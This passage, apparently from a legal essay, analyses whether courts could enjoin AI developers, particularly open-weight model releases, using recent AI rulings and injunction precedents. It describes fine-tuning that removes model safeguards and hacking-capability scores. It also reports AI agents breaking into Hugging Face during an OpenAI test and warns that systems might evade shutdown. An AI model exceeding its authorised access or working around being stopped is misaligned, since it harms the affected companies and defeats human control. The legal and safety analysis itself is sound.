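The six rulings below, all involving AI companies, offer a small test of all this, but not a systematic one, because they are simply ones that attracted attention. In four of them, someone asked a court to restrain a developer. Three of those plaintiffs succeeded, but the orders they won were modest. OpenAI had to stop using two names and keep one user's account locked. No judge stopped a company from training, offering or publishing a model.

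Music publishers failed to get a preliminary injunction in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2023, alleging that it had infringed their copyrights by training Claude on the lyrics of at least 500 songs. They asked for the injunction that November. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee denies Concord Music's motion for preliminary injunction* (2025), the case then moved from Tennessee to California, and the publishers filed the motion again in August 2024. Judge Eumi Lee denied it on 25 March 2025, 16 months after the first request. A ruling that took that long would come too late to stop the release of a model due out in a month.

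By then, Anthropic had agreed with the publishers to maintain filters that stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics, which left only the request to keep the lyrics out of future training. Judge Lee denied that request. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) gives the grounds as overbreadth and a failure to establish irreparable harm.

The judge's first ground for denying the injunction was its scope. The publishers could not tell her how many songs it would cover. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports that she called the scope "elusive and poorly defined" and thought the order would put an undue burden on Anthropic.

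To show irreparable harm, the publishers argued that Anthropic's unlicensed training was damaging their market for selling licences to other AI developers. Judge Lee found that they had given no specifics about how the training had weakened their negotiating position. Money could also cover any such loss, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. She did not decide whether the publishers would probably win, because she was unwilling to consider on a preliminary motion whether training on the lyrics was fair use, an exception to copyright.

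Of the six cases, this is the one in which irreparable harm, together with the vagueness of the request, most clearly decided the result. The publishers argued that courts should treat copyrighted works in "emerging technology markets with caution and care", an argument that people worried about AI often make in other forms. *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (Sookman, 2025) recounts that Judge Lee did not disagree, but said the publishers had failed to explain how this general proposition entitled them to an order. If anything, she thought caution favoured Anthropic, because the law on fair use was unsettled.

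### Two names and one account

Eleven months later, the same judge granted a preliminary injunction against an AI developer. Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos, had sued OpenAI for calling a feature of its Sora video generator "cameo", alleging harm to its brand. In February 2026, Judge Lee found that Cameo would probably prove trademark infringement and barred OpenAI from using the name, or anything confusingly similar, for any product, service or feature within Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026).

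Cameo had a legal advantage that the music publishers lacked. Courts used to presume irreparable harm once a trademark owner had shown that it would probably win, on the theory that damage to a reputation can't be measured in money. After *eBay* and *Winter* cast doubt on this presumption, courts disagreed about whether it had survived, and the trade journal Managing IP ran the headline *US courts in “disarray” over irreparable harm*. Congress restored the presumption in the Trademark Modernization Act of 2020, so the defendant now has to prove that the trademark owner does not face irreparable harm.

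With the presumption, a trademark motion depends mostly on who is likely to win the case. But the presumption may not explain the whole difference between Judge Lee's two rulings, because Cameo also asked for an order that OpenAI could easily understand and obey, and its claim did not depend on an unsettled defence like fair use.

The second name was "io". In May 2025, OpenAI bought a hardware company called io Products for $6.5 billion. A month later IYO, which makes wearable devices that people control without a screen, sued for trademark infringement. Judge Trina Thompson granted a temporary restraining order within weeks. OpenAI had no io device on sale, but the judge thought the injury was imminent because IYO had shown that OpenAI and io Products had a working prototype that would compete with IYO's product. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the order in December 2025.

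OpenAI then announced in February 2026 that it was dropping the name. A defendant's promise to stop can leave the plaintiff with little to fear, but this one appeared to last only until January 2027, about a month before the earliest date OpenAI had given for launching its hardware. Judge Thompson called that a "red flag" and granted the preliminary injunction on 23 April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using ‘io’ Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026) reports. A frontier developer that hopes to avoid an order by promising not to publish its weights should therefore make the promise last until judgment.

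Of the six cases, *Doe v. OpenAI* most resembles the scientists', because the plaintiff feared violence. An anonymous woman told a California state court in San Francisco that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. By her account, the chatbot fed his delusions, encouraged him to threaten her life, and produced false clinical reports describing her as dangerous, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She also alleged that OpenAI's automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and deactivated it, and that an employee restored it the next day.

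Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced felony charges, including communicating bomb threats. A court found him incompetent to stand trial, and he had recently left a mental health facility. The woman said he would certainly go back to ChatGPT to plan violence.

OpenAI suspended the account on 8 April, and she sued a day later. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order that kept the account locked until 6 May, when the court was to consider a longer order. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), he also told OpenAI to hand over the man's chat logs.

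Money clearly could not repair the harm she described, so this case satisfies the rule more easily than any of the others. But irreparable harm may not have decided the outcome. OpenAI had already locked the account, and keeping it locked for another three weeks barely burdened the company. The woman could also name the person she feared and describe what he had already done. The scientists, by contrast, would be asking a court to guard against users nobody has identified, and the order would affect everyone who wanted to use the model.

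### When the AI company asks for the order

In the last two cases, the developer asked a court to act quickly. On 7 May 2026, Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification", the generation of fake nude images of real people, to take effect on 1 August. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued on 27 July and two days later asked for an emergency order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) refused on 31 July. Judge Donovan Frank noted that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, and wrote that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate".

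He refused a preliminary injunction as well, on 4 September. He wrote that xAI would have acted sooner if it had "genuinely feared irreparable harm". *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes this passage and his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. Because he had more than one reason to refuse, xAI might well have lost even if it had sued in May.

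Courts commonly treat delay as evidence in this way, which makes it hard for people who fear a future AI model to decide when to sue. A judge may say the harm is too far off if they sue when a developer first mentions the model. If they wait until they have test results and a release date, the developer will cite the plaintiffs' published warnings from a year earlier and ask why they didn't sue then. Their best answer is probably that the new results or date changed what they knew, and they would have to file within days of getting that information.

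Anthropic did much better in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. It had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. In late February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. The department then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued, saying the government was punishing it for speaking publicly and that the measures would cripple its business.

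In March, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the measures were probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech and that Anthropic was already suffering irreparable harm from them. The finding of irreparable harm was necessary, but courts generally treat even a brief loss of free-speech rights as irreparable, so a plaintiff who shows a probable violation has usually shown the harm too. This is the pattern Bray describes, in which the decision depends mostly on the court's prediction about who will win.

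After the order, a federal court in California held in August that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. But the department had made a parallel designation under a different statute. Anthropic challenged that one in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

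## Is releasing a model's weights irreparable harm in the legal sense?

None of those six rulings concerned something the losing side could never take back. OpenAI, for example, can use the Cameo name again if it wins at trial. But if the scientists ask a judge to stop the release of a model's weights and the judge refuses, no later order can bring the weights back. Whether the release is irreparable harm also depends on what the scientists, or whoever else is suing, would lose by it.

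### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer publishes a model's weights by putting the files on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could take down its own page and offer a corrected version, but it could not make people delete the copies they already had.

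The developer also can't monitor how people use a model once its weights are public. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't see what strangers do with a copy on their own machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never recall weights it has released. Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, co-wrote the framework, so critics of open releases are not the only ones who raise this concern.

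Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of new examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) agrees that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Tse and colleagues note that people can also weaken safeguards by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary task.

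Researchers have tried to make models that resist this. "Unlearning" tries to erase dangerous knowledge after a model has acquired it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best unlearning methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment to the weights). Keeping the knowledge out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data, which made the model over ten times more resistant to relearning the material than methods applied after training did. But Casper and colleagues report that a similar filter was ineffective for gpt-oss. They also say it is an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because the skills for attacking and defending software overlap so closely.

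Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, recently tried to reduce its flagship model's hacking ability before releasing the weights. It put them on Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. The ability grew out of security material mixed into its general training, and Moonshot removed this material from two stages of training before the open release (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot then tested the model on software with recently disclosed flaws. A version trained without the removal broke into the software in 90.5% of tasks, and the published version did so in 81%. The rate for the previous model, Kimi K3, was 33.3% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The removal helped a little, but the published model is still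 far better at hacking than its predecessor, and anyone who downloads it can train it further.

A developer facing an injunction will probably point to its safeguards. That is a fair answer for a hosted model, and the judge can ask how well the safeguards work. But if the developer plans to release the weights, the judge should ask what the model could do after a determined person has retrained it.

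### A permanent act and a permanent loss

Publishing a model's weights is permanent, but so are many things that nobody would want a court to stop. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. A developer that publishes the weights of a small model that writes poetry can never get them back, but no one has grounds to complain.

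In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), a paper about injunctions, Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argues that some harms count as irreparable precisely because they are irreversible, and that it often makes sense to accept some loss to keep things as they are while learning more. This is the option value that Brooks wants judges to weigh, and it supports the scientists' case. If the judge delays the release for two months and the tests find nothing alarming, the developer can still publish, but if the judge allows the release and the tests then go badly, the court can no longer prevent it.

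But option value only explains why waiting can be worthwhile, and doesn't identify a loss. *Sunstein on Irreparability, Irreversibility, and Injunctions* (2018), a patent blog post, describes two further ideas from Sunstein that do. First, a loss can be "incommensurable", meaning that the thing lost is so different from other goods that money can't substitute for it. Death is the clearest example. Second, a court may not know how to assign a monetary value to the loss, either now or after it has happened. This idea fits a vaguer harm, such as living in a city where more people can now make a weapon.

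Sunstein also notes that either side can suffer irreversible harm. A company that has to wait may go out of business before it wins its case. A delayed model can also become obsolete, although the developer still has the weights and can publish them later.

Under *Winter*, the sonar case, the plaintiff must itself be likely to suffer irreparable harm. Because released weights can't be recalled, a court couldn't repair a loss caused by the release. But the plaintiff still has to say what the loss is and who would suffer it.

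### Secrets that stop being secret

Courts have long accepted that publication can cause irreparable harm. In *FMC Corp. v. Taiwan Tainan Giant Industrial Co.* (1984), the Second Circuit wrote that a trade secret once lost is "lost forever". A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, and although a judge can punish whoever disclosed it, the punishment doesn't make it secret again.

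In these cases, the company that sues is clearly the one harmed. It loses its secret when the information is published, no matter what others do with it or whether they read it.

In *Faiveley Transport v. Wabtec* (2009), the Second Circuit later set aside a trial judge's preliminary injunction in a dispute over subway brake designs. Faiveley said that Wabtec, which had once held a licence to make its brakes, was still using its trade secrets. The court said that irreparable harm might be presumed when a defendant is about to spread a secret to a wider audience, but not when the defendant only wants to use it to make money. Wabtec was guarding the designs as carefully as Faiveley would have, so damages could make up for any lost sales. A developer that hosts a model is in roughly Wabtec's position, since it uses the weights without passing them on, while an open-weight release makes them available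 to anyone.

If an employee copied a developer's weights and threatened to post them online, the developer could get an injunction quite easily on this reasoning. The scientists, however, are trying to stop the developer from publishing its own property. They have no secret to lose, so the trade-secret cases help them show that publication is permanent but not that it would harm them. To show harm, they would have to rely on what other people might do with the weights.

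### The 3D-printed gun files

The closest precedent on that point is a case about computer files that tell a 3D printer how to make gun parts. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted such files online at the end of 2012. The US State Department told it to take them down because it considered posting them online an export of arms. The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let it publish.

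The company lost, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned that a wrongful refusal would make the company wait to publish, while wrongly allowing publication would leave files posted during the lawsuit online essentially forever, even if the government went on to win. The scientists would make the same argument about weights.

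In 2018 the government reversed its position, settling with Defense Distributed and agreeing to allow publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued the State Department on 30 July. In *State of Washington et al v. United States Department of State* (Lasnik, 2018), Judge Robert Lasnik, in Seattle, granted a temporary restraining order on the afternoon of 31 July, hours before the company planned to offer the files for download. He granted a preliminary injunction on 27 August, after 11 more states had joined. He did not require the states to post a bond.

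The states didn't own the files, so they had to show some other loss. They argued that they would be harmed as governments. Plastic guns would get past the metal detectors at their courthouses and jails, so they would have to spend more on security. Their police would struggle to trace guns without serial numbers, and people barred by state law from owning a gun could print one. The states also argued on behalf of their more than 160 million residents, who might be shot with printed guns.

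Nearly all of this harm depended on strangers downloading the files, printing guns and using them. The federal government said it would enforce the law against undetectable guns, but Lasnik called this "small comfort" once such a gun had killed someone. He found it enough that the files would probably increase the threat of gun violence, and didn't ask the states to name a likely killer or predict a particular shooting.

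This is very helpful to anyone who wants to stop an open-weight release, but the case had several advantages that an AI case would lack. The States claimed that the government had skipped steps required by law, so they did not need to argue that publishing the files was itself illegal. Lasnik ordered the government to keep an existing restriction in place, and there is no such restriction on weights. He also had the State Department's own earlier findings that the files were dangerous, which the department had never explained away. The scientists might use a developer's published safety tests in a similar way. Finally, the defendants disputed only whether they would cause the harm, not whether it was irreparable.

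The plaintiffs were also governments. Federal courts generally require a plaintiff's injury to come from the defendant, not from the independent choices of someone outside the lawsuit. Lasnik applied a more lenient version of this rule because a state was complaining about skipped procedures. A private group would find it harder to sue over what unknown users might do, so a state attorney general would probably be a better plaintiff than the scientists.

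The states eventually lost. The government issued a new rule in 2020, and another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, blocked the part that affected the gun files. He too found that the states would probably suffer irreparable harm, according to Lawfare. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit set his order aside because it read the statute as barring courts from reviewing this kind of decision. It did not reject either judge's reasoning on irreparable harm, which a later court may find persuasive but is free to ignore.

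### Deaths, unpayable damages and loss of control

People who fear open-weight releases have several different harms in mind, and the rule treats them differently.

Deaths from an attack are the simplest case of irreparable harm, because money cannot replace a life and no defendant is likely to argue that it can. A developer might do better to argue that no one could build a biological weapon before the trial, so the judge can safely wait. That is a good argument when a final judgment could still prevent the harm, but it fails for published weights, because anyone who downloads them during the lawsuit will still have them afterwards. The court would be as unable to prevent an attack three years after the judgment as one the week before it. The Fifth Circuit reasoned the same way about the gun files.

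A developer's inability to pay all the damages matters most when the harm is purely financial. Suppose someone uses published weights to hack thousands of businesses, and each loses money. Courts normally treat lost money as reparable, but Laycock's list of exceptions includes insolvent defendants. The Second Circuit recognised this exception for preliminary injunctions in *Brenntag International Chemicals v. Bank of India* (1999).

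An AI catastrophe could easily be that expensive. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. At that rate, 100,000 deaths would come to $1.3 trillion, before counting injuries or property damage. Insurance might not cover the difference. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which several advocacy groups filed against leading developers in November 2026, cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic incident.

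That warning is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that insolvency is likely. In most insolvency cases the defendant is already in financial trouble. Here the developer is solvent today and would become insolvent only if the catastrophe occurred, so the plaintiff has to prove that the catastrophe is likely before the argument helps. A developer might also cite *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), in which the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't freeze a failing company's assets just to make sure that it can pay a later judgment. I would expect that objection to fail, 

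because the scientists would be asking the court to forbid the harmful act and would leave the developer's money alone.

Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways its operators did not intend and can't readily stop. In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, about 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. Perez warns that a capable system might work around an attempt to stop it, and that halting it in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

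If that happened on a large scale, an injunction would be useless, because courts give orders to people and companies, and a developer can't obey an order to stop something it no longer controls. That is a strong reason to act early, but a developer's loss of control doesn't by itself injure any particular plaintiff. Hugging Face was itself injured, though perhaps in a way that money could repair. A member of the public would have to show how an uncontrolled system was likely to harm them.

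Loss of control is also a weak reason to single out open-weight releases. The OpenAI agents escaped from a company's internal test, and publishing weights played no part. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. A dangerous system could plausibly be harder to shut down if thousands of people had copies, but a plaintiff would need evidence for that.

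### What a court can still stop in a hosted service

A court has more remedies available after a trial if the model is hosted. It can order the developer to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a government order, or to add filters or close accounts.

Hosted deployment can still cause irreparable harm, because a user who has obtained working instructions for a weapon keeps them after the developer switches the model off. To get an order before trial, the scientists would have to show that a user was likely to obtain similar information before judgment, despite the developer's safeguards.

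The contrast is weaker if a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and concludes that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is true, but the provider of a hosted model can shut down the fine-tuning service when it discovers the problem.

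Instead of banning a new model, a judge could let its developer host it immediately but forbid publishing the weights for a few months. The public would get most of the model's uses, although researchers who need the weights would have to wait. Such an order would resemble the staged deployment that Casper and colleagues recommend, in which a developer gives people limited access first, watches for unexpected uses, and only then decides whether to publish the weights.

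### What if similar weights are already public?

The developer's best reply is that stopping one release achieves nothing if people can already download a model just as dangerous. An injunction is supposed to prevent harm, and in that case it would come too late to do so.

Courts do accept this reply. In 1999, people began posting a program called DeCSS, which defeats the copy protection on DVDs. The trade group that licensed the protection sued in California to defend its trade secret, and in January 2000 it won a preliminary injunction against further posting. A state appeals court reversed that order in 2004, in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, because the program had already spread so widely by the time of the injunction that there was probably no secret left to protect.

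Defense Distributed made the same argument about its gun files, nine of which were already online. Lasnik rejected it for four reasons. It wasn't clear how easy the files were to find, and he thought an obscure copy online did not make a prominent new posting harmless. Nobody had shown that the earlier postings were lawful. Many other files were still unpublished. And the company's determination to publish, and the alarm this caused, suggested that publication would make a difference.

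The last reason is weak, since people can fight hard over something that has little practical effect. Whether earlier postings were lawful was a question under the export rules and has no obvious bearing on AI. The other two reasons are better, but the first depends on the facts. The Cato Institute's *Yes Washington First Amendment Even Protects Firearm Blueprints* objects that the files had been easily available for years. If so, Lasnik probably gave too little weight to the fact that some files were already public, although he was still right about the ones that weren't.

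For AI models, the reply depends on which models the developer compares its own with. Moonshot says it doesn't want its open weights to extend what AI can do in hacking, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That is the wrong comparison for this purpose, because the companies that run those closed models can still filter requests and withdraw access. The existence of those models therefore doesn't mean that a hacker already has an unrestricted model of the same quality.

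Moonshot could make a better comparison with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, against 81% for K3.1 Pro. A plaintiff who tried to block K3.1 Pro over its hacking ability would have had a serious problem, because anyone could get a model from DeepSeek that was slightly better at hacking. Moonshot's argument would have been much weaker if the best open model had been Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%.

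Models with similar scores can pose different levels of danger. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups can run or retrain them. A smaller model with the same abilities could make those abilities available to many more people, and its release would add to the risk even though it scored no higher. A model can also match its rivals at hacking but be much better at biology, so the comparison has to be about the specific harm the plaintiff fears.

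If courts look only at what each release adds, they may also miss how the danger accumulates. One developer publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and the next developer cites that model to justify its own. Each step looks harmless, but after ten of them the public has a model that no judge would have allowed at the start. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the government made a related argument, that emissions from new American cars were too small a part of climate change to matter, and the Supreme Court answered that a small contribution can still be enough to sue over. That ruling was about standing, however, and a plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must still show that the release in question is likely to cause irreparable harm.

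The reply is weakest for a model at the frontier, which by definition has few equals, though others may soon catch up. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If another developer, perhaps one outside the court's jurisdiction, will publish a similar model in eight months, the injunction prevents eight months of risk. That delay could still be valuable if software companies use it to fix flaws or governments use it to prepare for an attack, so the plaintiffs should be ready to say who would do what in that time.

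A judge could use test results to estimate how much a release would add to the risk from weights already public. US and UK government testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network along a 32-step path. It completed the path in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*, and Moonshot published its weights afterwards. The court could ask for the same test on the new model and on the best public weights, with the safeguards removed from both. If the new model does no better and is no easier to run, an injunction would prevent very little.

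## How likely must the harm be, and could evidence about AI meet that standard?

Even if those tests show that the new model is much better at planning a biological attack than anything people can already download, the scientists still have to say how likely an attack is, because people may never use the model for one. Courts disagree about how far a harm's severity can make up for its low probability.

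### Two ways to treat a small chance of a huge harm

Under *Winter*, the sonar case, the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, and Roberts did not say that this threshold drops when the harm is worse. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) set out a formula with no threshold for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago.

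In that case, a manufacturer of surgical staplers had cut off its US distributor, which sued and obtained a preliminary injunction that kept their contract going until trial. Posner upheld the injunction. Under the formula, a judge should grant an injunction if *P* × *Hp* exceeds (1 − *P*) × *Hd*, where *P* is the plaintiff's chance of winning, 1 − *P* is the defendant's, *Hp* is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the injunction is wrongly refused, and *Hd* is the irreparable harm to the defendant if it is wrongly granted.

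Posner also counts harm to third parties, adding it to the side it supports. The scientists could therefore count everyone an attack might kill, and the developer could count everyone who would have benefited from the model in the meantime.

Posner wrote that his formula was a compact statement of the factors courts already weighed, not a new legal standard. He admitted that judges usually can't put numbers on those factors, and he didn't either, describing the distributor's threatened loss only as "substantial." Judge Luther Swygert dissented, partly because he objected to reducing a complicated body of law to a simple formula.

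Weighing a feared catastrophe requires a second probability, because *P* measures only the chance that the scientists are right about the law, not the chance of an attack. This hardly mattered in the stapler case, because losing the contract would have hurt the distributor straight away. Here, *Hp* has to be the harm from the catastrophe multiplied by *q*, the chance that it happens before trial if the court does nothing.

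Take some invented numbers. The scientists have a 30% chance of winning, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and waiting for trial would cost the developer $2 billion that it could never recover. The formula favours the order if

0.3 × *q* × $10 trillion > 0.7 × $2 billion

The right side is $1.4 billion. The left side exceeds it once *q* is above about 0.05%, or roughly one chance in 2,100. If the evidence supports a *q* of 0.1%, the left side is $3 billion, more than twice the right side, and the judge should grant the order.

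Under *Winter*, the same judge should refuse the order, because a harm with a 0.1% chance of happening isn't likely. The scientists would also fail on the first factor, since a 30% chance of winning isn't a probable win. Even if they had a 90% chance of winning, the judge should still refuse the order under *Winter*, although the formula would favour it by 45 to 1.

### Which courts still use a sliding scale

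Before *Winter*, many appeals courts used a sliding scale, where a strong showing on one factor made up for a weaker showing on another. Ginsburg wrote in her dissent that the Supreme Court had never rejected this approach and that she did not believe it was doing so in *Winter*. Most of the appeals courts that considered the question over the next few years kept using a sliding scale.

The Second and Ninth Circuits still accept "serious questions" about liability if the hardships tip strongly towards the plaintiff. In the Seventh Circuit, the more likely the plaintiff is to win, the less the harms have to tip its way. The First and Third Circuits let a strong legal case offset a weaker showing of harm. The Fourth Circuit abandoned its sliding scale in 2009 and requires plaintiffs to prove each factor separately, and the Tenth Circuit adopted a similar approach in 2016. The D.C. Circuit has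 not decided whether a sliding scale is still allowed.

These scales would not help the scientists much, because they mostly relax *P* and the scientists' bigger problem is *q*. Even the Ninth Circuit's scale still requires that harm be likely.

Judges have also grown wary of calculating with probabilities. In an earlier Fourth Circuit case, the judges had multiplied a plaintiff's chances on each issue, using the example of a plaintiff who must win on five independent issues with a 75% chance on each, which gives about a 24% chance overall. The full court disavowed this method in April 2026, in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). Judge Toby Heytens, writing for nine of the fifteen judges, saw little value in asking a trial judge whether a plaintiff's chance on an issue was 70%, 75% or 80%,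 and noted that winning on one issue can change the odds on the next. The ruling was about the chance of winning rather than of harm, but a judge who won't distinguish 75% from 80% is unlikely to base a $2 billion order on the difference between 0.04% and 0.06%.

State courts may have more freedom to weigh a harm's size against its probability. Bray quotes a 2025 draft of the new Restatement, which Laycock helped write. The draft refers to "the nature, magnitude, and likelihood of any harm". Because it lists magnitude and likelihood together, a state judge who follows it could let one offset the other.

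### Should courts multiply?

People often multiply probability by harm in this way. They insure their houses against fire, for example, even though a fire is unlikely. Negligence law uses the same reasoning. Posner compared his formula to Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Under that test, a jury could find a developer negligent for running a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion disaster. It would be odd if a court could hold the developer liable after the disaster but had no power to stop it from taking the risk beforehand.

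Older support comes from the law of threatened nuisances. A 1919 treatise by John Norton Pomeroy, which the Seventh Circuit has quoted, says a mere possibility of future nuisance is not enough, but a court should act when the risk is "greater than a reasonable man would incur". A reasonable person might accept a 0.1% risk of a flooded cellar but not the same risk of a ruined country, so this test could require a lower probability when the threatened harm is more severe.

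A strict threshold also works badly for dangers that persist. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. No judge looking at the next year or two would call it likely, so every request for an injunction would fail, even though the catastrophe is slightly more likely than not to happen within 35 years.

If courts multiply the probability of harm by its size, a plaintiff who alleges a terrible enough harm will always win. US agencies value a prevented death at $13 million or so, which puts the deaths of 8 billion people at about $100 quadrillion. If the scientists allege human extinction and everything else in the example stays the same, the formula favours the order once *q* passes about one in 22 million. Nobody can tell a judge whether a risk is one in 20 million or one in 20 billion, so the evidence would stop mattering. Any plaintiff who alleged a large enough catastrophe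 would get an order, including the people who sued to stop particle colliders.

The developer can similarly argue that its model might help invent a vaccine that stops a pandemic, so the lives lost through delay belong on the other side of the formula. The judge would then be comparing two made-up numbers. Bray describes a similar problem in challenges to new regulations, where each side's experts offer their own "parade of horribles" and the court would learn much more by letting the rule take effect and watching. A court can do that with a hosted model, but not with published weights, which can't be recalled.

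A sensible compromise would be to require decent evidence for *q* before weighing the size of the harm. A judge would ignore a probability that no witness could defend, however severe the harm, but would not require the harm to be more likely than not. The Seventh Circuit took roughly this approach in a 2011 case about fish.

### The carp that could not be recalled

Around 1970, Asian carp escaped from fish farms and began moving up the Mississippi. They eat the small organisms that the rest of the food chain depends on, and they crowd out native fish. By 2009 the main population was about 60 miles from Lake Michigan and could reach it through Chicago's canals. Michigan, Minnesota, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin feared the carp would damage a $7 billion industry that depended on the Great Lakes. They sued the Army Corps of Engineers and Chicago's water district, which run the canals, for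 public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a public right.

The evidence that the fish had arrived was patchy. Searchers had found two carp in the waterway, one alive and one dead. Water from about a dozen places contained carp DNA, but a dead or distant fish could have shed it. The trial judge thought the states had at best a very modest chance of winning and refused a preliminary injunction.

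Judge Diane Wood, writing for the appeals court in *State of Michigan v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (Wood, 2011), thought the trial judge had demanded proof "too close to certainty". Because the potential harm was so large, she gave the states the benefit of the doubt on both their chances of winning and the likelihood of irreparable harm. She also thought the impossibility of undoing an invasion was a reason to be more open to the claim that the threat was real.

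Wood applied *Winter* and found its standard met. But she described the risk as "a non-trivial chance" of an invasion large enough to be a nuisance, which sounds well below 50%. The Supreme Court never put a number on "likely" in *Winter*, and Wood's opinion suggests that at least one appeals court will read the word generously when the harm is grave and permanent. On her approach, a 10% risk of catastrophe might qualify, though a 0.1% risk probably would not.

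The states still lost. They had compared the cost of their proposals with the whole loss that the carp would cause, but Wood held that a judge should count only how much the order would reduce the risk while the case was pending.

By that measure the proposals looked weak. The states wanted the defendants to close two locks, but the locks would have to open during floods, and fish might slip through even when they were shut. Screens over the remaining gates might not be ready before trial. The Corps had identified 18 other places where carp could cross into the Great Lakes, and the proposed order covered none of them. Closing the locks would also block police and fire boats and mean unloading cargo, at a cost of $70 million a year by the states' estimate and $150 million by the Corps's. A large group of federal and state agencies was already fighting the carp, and Wood thought an order would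 get in their way. She left the states free to try again if the agencies let their efforts lapse.

Her correction changes the worked example a great deal. Suppose other developers are about to publish similar weights, so that stopping this release would remove only a tenth of the risk. The break-even value of *q* then rises from about 0.05% to about 0.5%. At 0.1%, the formula now refuses the order as well. The scientists therefore need evidence about what the order would achieve, in addition to evidence that the model is dangerous. (They could at least say that no army of agencies is already doing the job. Perez notes that Congress has not created any federal system for stopping a dangerous AI model.)

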